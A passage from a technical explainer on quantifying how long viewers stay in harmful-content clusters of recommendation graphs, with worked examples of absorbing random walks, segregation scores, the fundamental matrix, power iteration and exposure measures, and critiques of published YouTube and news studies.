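The two columns treat "Other", the node that stands for everything outside the 349 channels, differently. On the channel graph, a walk ended when it reached "Other". On the video graph, "Other" received more than three quarters of the recommendations, so the team did not let walks go there. (The paper's text names the channel graph in both cases, but the explanation for excluding "Other" fits only the video graph.) The channel figures therefore leave out viewers who leave the tracked channels and later return. The video figures are too high because they describe a viewer who never leaves those channels. If walks on the video graph could also have stopped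 at "Other", only about one in 4,600 would have lasted five clicks at the alt-lite's average rate.

The 0.05% figure is also based on only about five walks out of 10,000, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.02% to 0.12%. That whole range is far below 4%, so the difference between the two kinds of recommendation is real.

The starting rule seems to have had a large effect. The average intellectual dark web channel sent 23% of its channel recommendations to the alt-lite, but walks from that community had only about a 10% chance of being on an alt-lite channel after one step. Excluding "Other", alt-lite channels sent about 0.7% of their video recommendations to the alt-right, more than ten times the share of walks that reached the alt-right in five steps. The most likely explanation is that the channels with the most subscribers, where most walks began, recommended more extreme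 channels less often than small channels did.

### Do people browse without memory?

All of these walks assume the Markov property, that the next step depends only on the current item. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2012) applied statistical tests to data from several web settings in *Are Web Users Really Markovian?* and concluded that users do not behave this way. Their tests estimate a chain's order, the number of recent pages that affect the next choice, which is one for a memoryless walk.

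Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, objected that the 2012 study had compared models by how well they fitted the data. A model with more memory always fits at least as well, because it can ignore the extra information, and it has many more probabilities to adjust. When Singer and colleagues generated clicks at random, the fit still improved as they added memory. The 2012 paper describes its main result as resting on formal tests of order, so the objection may not apply to the whole paper.

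Singer and colleagues then used methods that penalise complexity. Their largest dataset came from a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another using only links. For individual pages, every such method selected a model of order zero, in which even the current page has no influence. That can't be literally true of people following links. The data contained about 30 visits per page, too few to justify even a first-order model, so the result is only weak evidence about memory. Singer and colleagues still considered the memoryless model a practical choice for pages.

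Replacing each page with its topic left only 15 to 25 categories, with much more data for each one. Two sets of Wikipedia games now favoured order two, and ordinary browsing on the news site MSNBC favoured order three. This matters for recommendation graphs because "harmful" and "neutral" are also broad categories.

Movement between topics can appear to have memory even when each viewer's next click depends only on the current video. In the same two halves, 99% and 21% of clicks stay within the half. If viewers are equally likely to start in either, the chance that the next video is harmful is 60% after one harmful video and about 85% after two, since a viewer who has already stayed once is probably in the first half. This happens because the label "harmful" doesn't distinguish between the halves. A model with two states, harmful and neutral, would give an average time before exit of 2.5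 clicks, when the true average is about 51. Running the walk on individual items is therefore much safer than running it on communities or labels.

Arora and colleagues tested how closely memoryless walks resemble real reading by comparing Wikipedia's server logs from March 2021, in eight languages, with simulated walks that had the same starting articles and lengths. For most articles, knowing where readers came from gave very little information about where they went next. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), fewer than 10% of articles scored above 0.1. A few scored above 0.6, which means that readers arriving by different routes left by almost entirely different routes.

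The team also measured how far readers had moved in meaning from their first article. The simulated walks moved away faster than real readers did. In English, the gap was 11% after three clicks, 29% after five and 69% after nine. After nine clicks, English had the largest gap of the eight languages and Japanese the smallest, at 10%.

Arora and colleagues concluded that the simulated walks are good enough for most purposes, partly because long sequences are so rare. But the rare long sessions are the ones that matter when measuring harmful clusters. If viewers of recommended videos also stay closer to their starting subject than a memoryless walk does, the model will underestimate how hard clusters are to leave. The evidence supports the model reasonably well for exits that take two or three clicks, but there is very little support for an exit time of several hundred.

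Two studies from 2026 also find that memoryless models capture much of browsing but not all of it. Bertics and colleagues analysed 70,770 attempts at Wikispeedia, another game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another. They estimated click probabilities from half of the players, used these to simulate memoryless walks, and compared the results with the other half. For each article, they took 15 five-click paths that left it and recorded where the paths split. The memoryless walks were much closer to real players than walks that chose links at random, with an average standardised difference of 0.34 compared with 0.83, but they did not reproduce how long groups of players stayed together. Some of what looks like memory may be planning, because players have a target article, whereas people watching recommended videos often have no target.

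*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) tried to predict which website a person would visit next. A random walk on a graph of past visits was right 71.4% of the time, and adding a model of the recent sequence raised this to 79.4%. The full gain from using recent browsing history may be larger than 8 percentage points, because the walk already used some of it by usually restarting from recently visited sites.

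### Putting memory into the state

A researcher who thinks the previous item affects the next step can still use a memoryless walk by including that item in the state. For example, "on B" splits into "on B, having come from A" and "on B, having come from C". The next step then depends only on the current state. The same method works for any number of previous items.

In the opening example, a viewer on either fake-cure video had an 80% chance of clicking through to the other, which gave an average of five clicks before exit. Suppose the chance is 80% for the first click but rises to 90% for anyone who has watched two fake-cure videos in a row. The average becomes 1 + 0.8 × 10, or nine clicks. If viewers instead get bored and the chance falls to 60%, the average is 1 + 0.8 × 2.5, or three clicks. The chance of a first click is 80% in all three cases, so data on first clicks can't show which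 case is correct.

A model that remembers earlier videos needs much more data. A graph of 31,524 videos with ten recommendations each has about 315,000 click probabilities. Including the previous video multiplies this by ten, to 3.2 million, and including the one before that multiplies it by ten again. A video with 24 recorded clicks would have an average of 2.4 for each of ten possible previous videos, far too few to estimate ten probabilities. Without fixed lists of recommendations, the number of probabilities grows even faster. The game data that Singer and colleagues used contain about 11 million page visits, but there are about 130 billion possible pairs of pages.

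Adding a viewer's entire history would restore the Markov property completely, but almost every history would then be unique and there would be nothing to average. A summary is more practical. Counting the harmful videos watched so far, up to a maximum of five, creates at most six versions of each item. Sorting viewers into two types, such as casual and committed, creates two, although the researcher then has to infer each viewer's type from their behaviour. (Preferences that change from week to week need a model of feedback loops.)

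Personalised recommendations are harder to model, because the viewer's history affects which items are recommended as well as which one the viewer picks. The model's state then has to include whatever the recommender uses, which might be months of viewing. An outside researcher can record the lists shown to a few test accounts with different histories, but can't observe the full state.

### Going back, starting again and opening tabs

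The back button breaks the Markov property because where it leads depends on how the viewer reached the current item. Including the previous item in the state is enough to model one press, but modelling several presses in a row requires the whole path. Autoplay preserves the Markov property if it always starts the current video's top recommendation. If it skips videos the viewer has already watched, the state has to include those too.

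A restart is easier to model. If viewers sometimes jump to an item drawn from a fixed probability distribution, as the random surfer does, the Markov property still holds. If they return to the item where their session began, the researcher can analyse each starting item separately and add a link to it from every other item.

If a session begins on a harmful item, going back cannot produce the first exit, because every item the viewer has seen until then is harmful. Suppose each click on a recommendation has a 20% chance of leading out of harmful content, but one move in ten is a press of the back button or a return to the start. The chance of leaving on each move then falls from 20% to 18%, and the average time before exit rises from 5 moves to about 5.6. Going back can still make a later exit more likely if the earlier item had more neutral recommendations than the current one.

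Haddadan and colleagues proved a general limit on how much going back or restarting can distort an estimate. If the average time to reach the other side, subject to the cap, is at most *b* steps, and a reader goes back or restarts up to *r* times, the chance of needing more than 4*br* steps is at most one in four. With an average of five steps and two returns, the chance of needing more than 40 steps is at most 25%. The limit is loose, but it shows that a few returns can't make a short exit time enormous for most readers.

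Tabs are a bigger departure from the model, because one person can follow several paths at once. *Stochastic Models for Tabbed Browsing*, by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, models browsing as a walk that can split into new tabs, each of which later closes. This explained 15% to 25% of the difference between measured browsing and the predictions of a simple random surfer. In server logs, such a session appears as a branching tree, as does one in which a reader goes back and clicks a second link. Arora and colleagues picked one random path through each tree, from the first page to the end of a branch, so that people with many tabs would not count more than others. If a viewer opens five harmful videos from the same list in separate tabs, this method records only one.

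## Computing the expected time before exit

Once a researcher has chosen the links, labels and click probabilities, they can compute the segregation scores by solving one equation per harmful item. Fabbri and colleagues score a whole graph by its highest-scoring harmful item, so their published figures in the hundreds describe the worst starting point rather than a typical one.

### One equation for each harmful item

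Let p(u, v) be the probability that a viewer on item u clicks through to item v, and let z(u) be the segregation score of u, the average number of clicks a walk from u takes to reach its first neutral item. The viewer on u always makes at least one click. If it leads to a neutral item, the count stops there. If it leads to a harmful item v, the viewer has another z(v) clicks to go on average, because a memoryless walk that arrives at v behaves exactly like one that started there. So

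z(u) = 1 + the sum of p(u, v) × z(v) over all harmful items v.

The score is also the average number of harmful items the viewer watches in a row, counting the first, since the viewer leaves one harmful item with each click.

Suppose a site has three harmful videos, A, B and C, and several neutral ones. (C was neutral in the opening example.) Every video has three recommendations, which viewers click with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from top to bottom. A's list is B, C and a neutral video. B's list is A, C and a neutral video. C's list is A and then two neutral videos.

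| From | To A | To B | To C | To neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three equations are

z(A) = 1 + 0.5 z(B) + 0.3 z(C)

z(B) = 1 + 0.5 z(A) + 0.3 z(C)

z(C) = 1 + 0.5 z(A).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(A) − z(B) = −0.5 × (z(A) − z(B)), so z(A) and z(B) are equal. Substituting z(A) for z(B) and 1 + 0.5 z(A) for z(C) in the first equation gives z(A) = 1.3 + 0.65 z(A). A and B therefore each have a score of 1.3 / 0.35 = 26/7, or about 3.71 clicks, and C has a score of 20/7, or about 2.86.

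Half of C's clicks lead straight out, and the other half lead to A, where the viewer has an expected 3.71 clicks to go. The expected wait from C is therefore longer than the two clicks one might estimate from C's list alone.

### The fundamental matrix

Larger graphs need the same equations in matrix form. Let M_hh be the table of click probabilities from harmful items to harmful items, which in the example is the three columns for A, B and C. Let I be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let **1** be a column of ones. The equations become z = **1** + M_hh z, and solving for z gives

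z = (I − M_hh)⁻¹ **1**.

The inverse, F = (I − M_hh)⁻¹, is the fundamental matrix. Its entry for u and v is the average number of times that a walk from u is on v before it leaves, counting the start as a visit. Multiplying by **1** adds up each row, which gives the total number of harmful items watched. In the example, with rounded figures:

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Score |
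|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 3.71 |
| B | 1.24 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 3.71 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.43 | 2.86 |

The (u, v) entry of the *k*th power of M_hh is the probability that a walk from u is on v after *k* clicks without having left. Adding these probabilities for every *k* from zero upwards gives the expected number of visits to v, so F should equal I + M_hh + M_hh² and so on. *Absorption and Reward*, a chapter of online lecture notes, briefly proves that this sum is the inverse of I − M_hh. Multiplying the sum by M_hh raises each power by one, leaving every term of the original sum except I. Therefore M_hh F = F − I, which rearranges to (I − M_hh) F = I.

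The matrix gives more detail than the scores. A and B have the same score, but a viewer who starts on A sees A 1.90 times on average, while one who starts on B sees it 1.24 times. That difference matters if A is much worse than B. The matrix also shows where walks leave. A walk from A visits C 0.86 times on average, and half of the clicks from C lead out, so about 43% of these walks leave from C, even though C accounts for less than a quarter of the visits.

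Every walk in the example leaves exactly once, so multiplying the expected visits to each node by the chance of leaving from it, then adding the results, must give 1. For a walk that starts at A, 0.2 × 1.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 1, apart from rounding. This is a useful check on a program's output.

### If every harmful item sends on the same share

The equations have a simple solution if every harmful item sends the same share *h* of its clicks to harmful items. All the scores are then equal, so z = 1 + hz, and

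z = 1 / (1 − h).

The probability that a walk is still on harmful items after *k* clicks is *h* to the power *k*, which gives the full distribution of exit times as well as the average.

| Share *h* | Average clicks | Median clicks | Clicks until 90% of walks have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 |

The average is higher than the median because a few walks last very long. With *h* at 0.9, half of the walks have left by the seventh click, but 12% are still on harmful items after 20. A walk is more likely to leave on the first click than on any other, however high the average is.

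The formula is also very sensitive to *h* when *h* is close to 1. Raising *h* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a click, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 100. To distinguish a score of 100 from one of 200, a researcher has to know whether viewers leave on 1% of clicks or 0.5%, and few sources of recommendation data are that accurate.

Real items send different shares to harmful items, but every score still lies between the values the formula gives for the lowest and highest shares in the graph. In the example, the shares are 0.5 and 0.8, so the scores lie between 2 and 5. The item with the highest score, z, must send a share of at least 1 − 1/z to harmful items, because none of the items it links to can have a higher score.

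Repeatedly multiplying by M_hh gives the distribution for an uneven graph. Of the walks that start on A, 80% are still on harmful videos after one click, 55% after two and 39.5% after three, so the median is three clicks. Half of the walks that start on C leave on the first click. After the first few clicks, about 71% of the remaining walks stay on harmful videos at each further click, and the starting point hardly affects this rate. The rate is the largest eigenvalue of M_hh and determines how common very long stays are.

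### What the published scores mean

The next table applies the formula to the highest scores that Fabbri and colleagues report, assuming that every item in the worst cluster sends on the same share of viewers. The last column shows how many harmful items a viewer would watch in a row if they had a 10% chance of stopping after each one.

| Graph | Highest score | Implied *h* | Median clicks | Harmful items in a row, with stopping |
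|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 5 links | 589 | 0.9983 | about 410 | 9.8 |
| YouTube, 10 links | 719 | 0.9986 | about 500 | 9.9 |
| YouTube, 20 links | 328 | 0.9970 | about 230 | 9.7 |
| News, September | 30 | 0.967 | about 20 | 7.7 |
| News, October | 335 | 0.9970 | about 230 | 9.7 |

The YouTube figures come from the graphs of videos with at least 100,000 views. Lowering the minimum to 10,000 views more than triples the number of videos but barely changes the scores, which become 598, 718 and 331. The same clusters probably set the maximum in both versions.

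The score describes the links better than it describes actual viewing, since 589 videos of ten minutes each would take 98 hours to watch. If viewers are equally likely to click any of the five recommendations, each visit to a video with a neutral link has at least a one-in-five chance of ending the walk, so a walk makes at most five such visits on average. An average walk from the worst starting point includes 589 videos, so at least 584 of them have only harmful recommendations.

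Including a chance of stopping greatly shortens long expected runs. With *h* at 0.9983 and a 10% chance of stopping, the probability of continuing to another harmful item is 0.9 × 0.9983, or about 0.898, and the average run is 1 / (1 − 0.898), or about 9.8 items. The average run cannot exceed ten items in any cluster, because the average session is ten items long. Scores of 328 and 719 become 9.7 and 9.9, which are practically the same. In the three-video example, the same chance of stopping shortens the run only from 3.71 to 2.96.

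The difference between a score of 3 and a score of 30 matters for ordinary sessions. Lowering a score from 700 to 300 would be a large percentage reduction, but it would matter only for extraordinarily long sessions and do almost nothing for viewers who stop after ten videos.

### Why the crawled links give a much lower figure

In the crawl behind these YouTube graphs, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that the harmful communities sent 12% to 21% of their video recommendations to themselves or one another. If everything in "Other" is neutral, these links suggest an average stay of 1.1 to 1.3 clicks, and the score of 589 is almost 500 times as high.

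Removing "Other" raises the average stay to between about four and eight clicks, which explains part of the gap. Coupette and colleagues, who followed much the same procedure as Fabbri and colleagues, removed "sinks", videos with no recorded recommendations of their own, before they estimated the links. Most videos outside the tracked channels would be sinks because the crawler would not have opened them, so removing sinks deletes the most common way out.

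Rebuilding the links probably lengthens the stays further, because keeping only the videos with the highest estimated relevance can mean that a harmful video's list contains only harmful videos. Computing scores for the same videos from both sets of lists, with "Other" treated the same way, would show how large this effect is.

The largest part of the gap may come from comparing a maximum with an average. Coupette and colleagues report the highest score and the total of all scores for their news graphs, with a 5% chance of stopping after each article. For graphs with five links per article and one set of labels, dividing the total by the number of harmful articles gives an average of 2.1 for the January 6 articles, 3.4 for those on COVID-19 and 4.0 for the full collection. The highest score is 19.99 in all three, which is five to ten times the average even though the chance of stopping limits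 every score to 20. Without that limit, the ratio could be far greater. If 1% of harmful videos had a score of 589 and the rest had a score of 5, the average would be only about 11.

The figure of about 1.2 clicks is the more believable of the two for a typical logged-out viewer in 2019, provided that most of "Other" was harmless, because it comes from recommendations that YouTube actually displayed. But it averages over whole communities, so it can't rule out a small cluster that is very hard to leave. The score of 589 shows that the rebuilt graph has such a cluster, but whether the real site had one is unknown.

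### Computing the scores on a large graph

The larger YouTube graphs contain about 45,000 harmful videos, so the fundamental matrix would have about two billion entries and take up 16 gigabytes. Fabbri and colleagues used an approximation called power iteration instead of computing the inverse exactly.

To find the scores this way, a program starts with a guess of zero for every harmful item. It puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equations, uses the results as the new guesses, and repeats. In the example, the guesses for A are 1, 1.8, 2.35 and 2.75 after the first four rounds and 3.59 after ten, compared with the true score of 3.71. After *t* rounds, the guess equals the average time before exit when any stay longer than *t* clicks is counted as *t* clicks. The guess is therefore always too low, and stopping early underestimates the longest stays.

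Each round adds at most one click to a score, so reaching 719 takes at least 719 rounds. If the share *h* is the same throughout the cluster, getting within 1% of that score takes about 3,300 rounds. Each round needs one multiplication for every link between harmful items, so an ordinary computer can run this many rounds quickly.

Fabbri and colleagues took their method from *Absorbing random-walk centrality* (Mavroforakis, Mathioudakis and Gionis, 2015), which studies how to choose a few nodes that random walks will reach quickly. The 2015 version starts with a probability distribution over starting points, moves it forward one click at a time, and adds up the share of walks that have not yet left. The sum is a single average time before exit for that mix of starting points, which is what a researcher needs if the site can supply data on where sessions begin.

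Their program stops when the latest addition falls below a chosen threshold, so it can badly underestimate the average if only a few sessions get trapped. Suppose that 99% of sessions leave on the first click and the other 1% start in a cluster with a score of 589. The average is about 6.9 clicks, but after one click the share of walks still on harmful items is just under 1%. A program with a threshold of 0.01 would stop there and report an average of about one click. Using a much smaller threshold or computing a score for each item separately avoids this.

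The calculation takes far fewer rounds if viewers have a chance of stopping after each item. Coupette and colleagues show that if this chance is α, the error after *k* rounds is at most (1 − α)^k / α. With a 5% chance of stopping, about 150 rounds bring the error below 0.01 clicks, whatever the size of the graph. Without a chance of stopping, the same accuracy for a score of 589 would take about 6,500 rounds.

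Simulating walks and averaging their lengths can also estimate the expected time before exit. This is especially useful for models with boredom, back buttons or tabs, where listing every possible state would be impractical. For long stays, the standard deviation of the walk lengths is about as large as their average, so 10,000 walks from one item give a standard error of about 1% of that item's expected time.

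Simulation is a poor way to find the highest score, though. With 100 walks per item, each estimate has a standard error of about 10%. Even if 15,000 items all had the same true score, the highest estimate would be roughly 40% too high, because it would belong to the item with the largest upward error. Running new walks from the top-scoring items and discarding the old walks removes this bias.

### Groups with no way out

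Suppose A and B list only each other. The equations become z(A) = 1 + z(B) and z(B) = 1 + z(A), which together require z(A) = 2 + z(A). No finite number satisfies this, because the walk never leaves. The matrix I − M_hh is singular, meaning it has no inverse.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, an online textbook chapter, excludes this case because its definition requires a route from every state to an absorbing one. Under that condition, a walk eventually leaves with probability 1, according to a theorem in Dartmouth lecture slides. Princeton LIPS's *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* explains that the fundamental matrix exists because the probabilities of still being in transient states shrink to zero. In a closed group, these probabilities always add up to 1, so the expected number of visits grows without limit.

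The expected time before exit is also infinite for every harmful item from which a walk can enter the closed group before reaching a neutral item. For example, if an item sends 99% of its viewers directly to neutral videos and 1% into a closed pair, its average exit time is infinite, even though its median is one click.

Short lists make closed groups more likely. With five recommendations per item, six items can form a closed group by recommending only one another. The news graphs that Coupette and colleagues built seem to contain such groups. With a 5% chance of stopping at each step, a closed group has a score of 20, and 150 rounds of power iteration give 19.99, the maximum they report for all three five-link graphs. For the January 6 articles, the maximum falls to 5.79 with ten links and 4.05 with twenty. That is consistent with a handful of nearly identical articles whose longer lists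 have to include articles from outside the group.

Before computing any scores, a researcher can find closed groups by tracing links backwards from the neutral items. Any harmful item this search does not reach has no path to a neutral item. The number of such items is worth reporting separately, since an average or maximum that includes them is either infinite or depends on how many rounds the program ran.

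### How one wrong label can change the maximum

Suppose every video in a harmful group sends 99% of its clicks to the rest of the group and 1% to a neutral news report about it, so the group's score is 100. The report's recommendations send 90% of clicks back to the group and 10% to other neutral videos. If someone labels the report harmful by mistake, the group's score rises to 1,010, because a click on the report no longer counts as an exit and most viewers who reach it go straight back to the group.

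The opposite error, labelling a harmful video neutral, can hide a group. If 20 of the 99 percentage points go to one very popular harmful video, labelling that video neutral cuts the score of the others from 100 to 4.8. This is a serious risk in the YouTube graphs because their links are concentrated on a few harmful videos.

Mavroforakis and colleagues proved that adding an absorbing node shortens walks by less when the graph already has more of them. In recommendation graphs, wrongly labelling an item neutral therefore distorts the scores most where neutral items are scarce, which is also where scores tend to be highest.

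Coupette and colleagues call the maximum "brittle". When they also counted antifeminist channels as harmful, Fabbri and colleagues' method for lowering the maximum could no longer lower it. Coupette and colleagues also added random errors to the labels of a YouTube graph and measured how the harm met over a whole session changed. The median change was close to zero with a moderate number of errors, but a few items changed a lot, and the largest changes made items look safer than they were. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring items by hand would catch false alarms, but finding hidden groups also requires checking the neutral items that appear in the most lists.

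## Choosing a measure of risk

A site with thousands of harmful items has thousands of segregation scores, and anyone comparing two versions of the site needs to combine them into one number. Different ways of combining them can give very different answers. Coupette and colleagues built graphs of the articles about January 6 with five recommendations per article and with twenty. With twenty, the highest score was 80% lower and the sum of scores was 29% lower, but viewers would meet only 3% less harmful content over a whole session.

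### The highest score and the sum

Fabbri and colleagues define the segregation of a graph as its highest score,

Z = the maximum of z(u) over all harmful items u.

Z measures how long a viewer might be stuck after starting in the worst possible place. It suits content so dangerous that a single tight cluster is unacceptable, such as videos that encourage suicide. In the three-video example, Z is 3.71.

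A maximum ignores every item but the worst. A site with ten equally bad clusters could fix nine of them without changing Z. The maximum also becomes uninformative when a graph contains closed groups. Coupette and colleagues report a maximum of 19.99 for 22 of their 36 combinations of articles, list length and labels, just under the ceiling of 20 set by their 5% chance of stopping. In the full news collection, going from five links to twenty reduced the sum of the scores by 31% but left the maximum at 19.99.

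The sum of scores depends on every harmful item. In the example it is 3.71 + 3.71 + 2.86, or about 10.3. A site that doubles in size will roughly double its sum even if no viewer is worse off, so the average (here 3.43) is better for comparing sites. The average measures how long a viewer is expected to take to leave when starting from a harmful item picked at random, though a few extreme items can still dominate it.

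### Capping the walk

The bubble radius of Haddadan and colleagues is the average exit time with each walk's count capped at *t* clicks:

B(u) = the average of min(t, T(u)),

where T(u) is the number of clicks the walk from u takes to reach the other kind of item. Stopping power iteration after exactly *t* rounds gives this value. With a cap of five, the radius of A is about 3.03 and the radius of C is 2.37.

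The cap makes this a good measure for short sessions. It also makes simulation reliable, because no single walk can change the average much. Haddadan and colleagues prove that (t² / ε²) × ln(2n / δ) walks per item are enough to estimate all *n* radii to within ε clicks, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the smaller YouTube graph of 31,524 videos and a cap of ten clicks, about 5,600 walks per video would put every estimate within half a click of its true value, with 95% confidence.

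They then call the items that are hardest to leave "parochial" and define structural bias as the sum of those items' radii. In their experiments, an item is parochial if its radius is at least five clicks. On Wikipedia, 86% of the pages on one side of the abortion debate and 89% on the other were parochial. For politics, the figures were 26% and 42%.

Structural bias includes both sides because Haddadan and colleagues study opposing opinions and want readers on each side to come across the other. That doesn't suit harmful content. Suppose that 10% of the clicks from neutral videos in the example lead to A, and the rest lead to other neutral videos. With a cap of five, a neutral video has a radius of 4.10, higher than A's. If the neutral videos stopped recommending A, their radius would rise to 5, so the structural bias would get worse even though the site had become safer. Adding up only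 the harmful items avoids this problem.

The threshold causes another problem. An item whose radius falls from 5.0 to 4.9 drops out of the sum, which therefore falls by 5 even though viewers leave only a tenth of a click sooner. (Despite the similar name, the "bubble escape potential" used for short-video feeds is a separate measure.)

### Random walk controversy

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, wanted to identify the Twitter topics that divide people into camps. Their nodes are users, and a link means that one user retweeted or followed another. An algorithm splits the users into two sides, X and Y, and the most connected users on each side count as authorities. A walk starts from a random user on a randomly chosen side and ends when it reaches an authority on either side. The score is

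RWC = P_XX × P_YY − P_YX × P_XY,

where P_XY is the share of the walks ending on side Y that started on side X. Every walk that ends on X started on one side or the other, so P_XX and P_YX add up to 1, as do P_YY and P_XY. The formula therefore simplifies to P_XX + P_YY − 1. If 80% of the walks ending on each side also started there, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that the starting side makes no difference to where walks end.

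On a recommendation graph, the most recommended harmful and neutral videos could serve as the authorities. The score would then measure whether viewers who start on harmful videos tend to end up at the harmful authorities or the neutral ones. It would not measure how long they take to get there, because it counts a walk of two clicks the same as a walk of 200.

Scores from different studies may not be comparable, even under the same name. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the walk repeatedly restarts on the side where it began, and the score depends on how much time it spends at authorities. For two large groups with no links between them, where everyone in each group links to one central figure, the original formula gives a score of 1. The later version gives about 0.92 if the walk has a 15%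 chance of restarting at each step.

Software settings matter as well. *Random Walk Controversy*, the documentation for the network analysis package netseg, gives a score of 0.24 for an example based on retweets from the 2010 US midterm elections. However, 8,154 of the 10,000 walks ended prematurely, so the score is based on fewer than a fifth of the walks. The package has two ways to extend the score to three or more groups. On the same artificial network of three groups, one gives 0.15 and the other 0.52, although the two runs also used different limits on walk length.

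A more basic problem is that random networks can have high scores. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, shuffled the links of real Twitter networks while keeping each user's number of links the same, then split the shuffled networks into two sides again. The network for a UK election debate scored 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. A Finnish network about a proposed law on transgender rights scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. The Finnish network looks more divided on raw scores, but subtracting the shuffled averages gives 0.30 for the UK network and −0.06 for the Finnish one.

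Part of a shuffled network's polarisation score comes from the splitting algorithm, which looks for two groups and can find them even in random links. A recommendation graph with harmful items already labelled doesn't need that step. The rest comes from very popular nodes, which are common in recommendation graphs and stop walks before they can cross to the other side. Salloum and colleagues tested eight measures on 203 networks and found that correcting for shuffled scores improved the measures' ability to identify polarised networks by 38% to 220%, and that the correction mattered more than the choice of measure. Comparing against shuffled networks would also be useful for segregation scores, since a site where most items are harmful will have long exit times even if its links are unrelated to the labels.

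### Counting what happens after the first exit

Coupette and colleagues object that time before exit stops counting at the first neutral item, whereas real viewers keep clicking. They illustrate this with two graphs of four neutral and three harmful items, where each item has three recommendations. In both graphs the harmful items recommend only neutral ones, so every segregation score is 1, the lowest possible. In the first graph, the neutral items link back to the harmful ones, so long walks keep moving between the two kinds. In the second, each neutral item recommends the other three, so a viewer who leaves the harmful items never returns.

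The difference between the two graphs can be large. Suppose that the neutral items in the first graph recommend only the three harmful items, and that viewers have a 10% chance of stopping after each item. A viewer who starts on a harmful item then sees an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, harmful items, and one who starts on a neutral item sees about 4.7. In the second graph, the averages are 1 and 0. The averages for all seven starting points add up to 34.7 in the first graph and 3 in the second.

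That sum is the total exposure. Each item u has a cost c(u) between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as possible), and its exposure x(u) is the expected cost of a whole session that starts there:

x(u) = c(u) + the sum of p(u, v) × x(v) over all items v.

Here p(u, v) includes the chance that the session continues, so the probabilities from each item add up to less than 1. No item is absorbing, and the session can end anywhere. In matrix form, with P as the table of these probabilities for all items, neutral ones included, the total exposure is

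f = **1**ᵀ F **c**, where F = (I − P)⁻¹.

F is again a fundamental matrix. Multiplying it by the column of costs **c** gives the exposure of each starting item, and multiplying the result by the row of ones **1**ᵀ adds up these exposures.

The three-video example now needs the links from neutral videos, 10% of which lead to A as before. With a 10% chance of stopping after each video, and writing N for a neutral video, the equations are

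x(A) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 x(B) + 0.3 x(C) + 0.2 x(N))

x(B) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 x(A) + 0.3 x(C) + 0.2 x(N))

x(C) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 x(A) + 0.5 x(N))

x(N) = 0.9 × (0.1 x(A) + 0.9 x(N)).

The last equation gives x(N) = 0.47 x(A), and substituting this into the others gives the rest.

| Start | Harmful videos before the first exit | Harmful videos in the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2.96 | 4.45 |
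| C | 2.33 | 3.95 |
| Neutral | not scored | 2.11 |

When a viewer starts on A, a third of the harmful videos they see come after the first exit. A viewer who starts on a neutral video sees about two harmful videos, and the exit measure counts none of them. If the site has seven neutral videos, the total exposure is 27.6, and more than half of it comes from sessions that start on neutral videos.

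### What exposure misses

Exposure does not distinguish between harmful items in an unbroken run and the same number scattered through a session. In the alternating graph above, a viewer who starts on a harmful item sees 5.3 harmful items, always with a neutral one in between. Suppose that on another site, 90% of clicks from harmful items lead to harmful items, and neutral items never link to harmful ones. With the same chance of stopping, a viewer who starts on a harmful item sees 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) harmful items one after another, which is also 5.3.

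Which site is worse depends on the harm. If each graphic video harms the viewer independently of the others, the order in which they appear hardly matters. If the concern is that someone hears a false medical claim ten times without hearing it challenged, unbroken runs are probably worse, and time before exit is the better measure.

Exposure can also look low on a site with very tight clusters. Coupette and colleagues built a graph from YouTube videos with at least 100,000 views and five recommendations each, and 40% of the videos were harmful. With a 5% chance of stopping after each video, the average session was 20 videos long and included 6.5 harmful ones, fewer than the eight or so expected from picking 20 at random. Yet Fabbri and colleagues found exit times in the hundreds when they built similar graphs.

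### Session length and graded harm

Total exposure depends heavily on how long the modelled sessions last. When Coupette and colleagues raised the chance of stopping on this YouTube graph from 5% to 10% and then 20%, average exposure fell from 6.5 to 3.4 and then 1.7. But sessions shortened almost proportionally, so the harmful share of a session stayed between 33% and 35%. Reporting that share as well makes it easier to compare studies that assume different session lengths.

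The harm ratings matter almost as much. With a 5% chance of stopping, average exposure is 6.5 if the alt-right, the alt-lite and the "intellectual dark web" are rated equally harmful. Counting antifeminist channels as equally harmful too raises it to 8.5. The two sets of graded ratings give 4.5 and 2.6, and the difference comes mainly from how harmful the "intellectual dark web" is rated in each. Neither rating is a measurement, so an audit that uses graded ratings should report results for several plausible sets.

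Grading also assumes that harm adds up. An exposure of 2 could mean two videos with a harm score of 1 each or ten with a score of 0.2 each, and few people would consider these equivalent if the two videos explained how to make a weapon. Reporting the most serious category separately is a simple safeguard against hiding this difference.

### Weighting by real traffic

The row of ones gives every starting item equal weight, which Coupette and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many applications. Replacing it with **w**ᵀ, a row of the share of sessions that start on each item, gives the expected harm per session, **w**ᵀ F **c**.

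This can reverse a comparison. The first system is the example site, which has three harmful and seven neutral videos. In the second system, 95% of the clicks from each harmful video lead to harmful videos, but only 3% of the clicks from neutral videos do. In both systems, viewers have a 10% chance of stopping after each video, except in the first row, which ignores stopping.

| Measure | First system | Second system |
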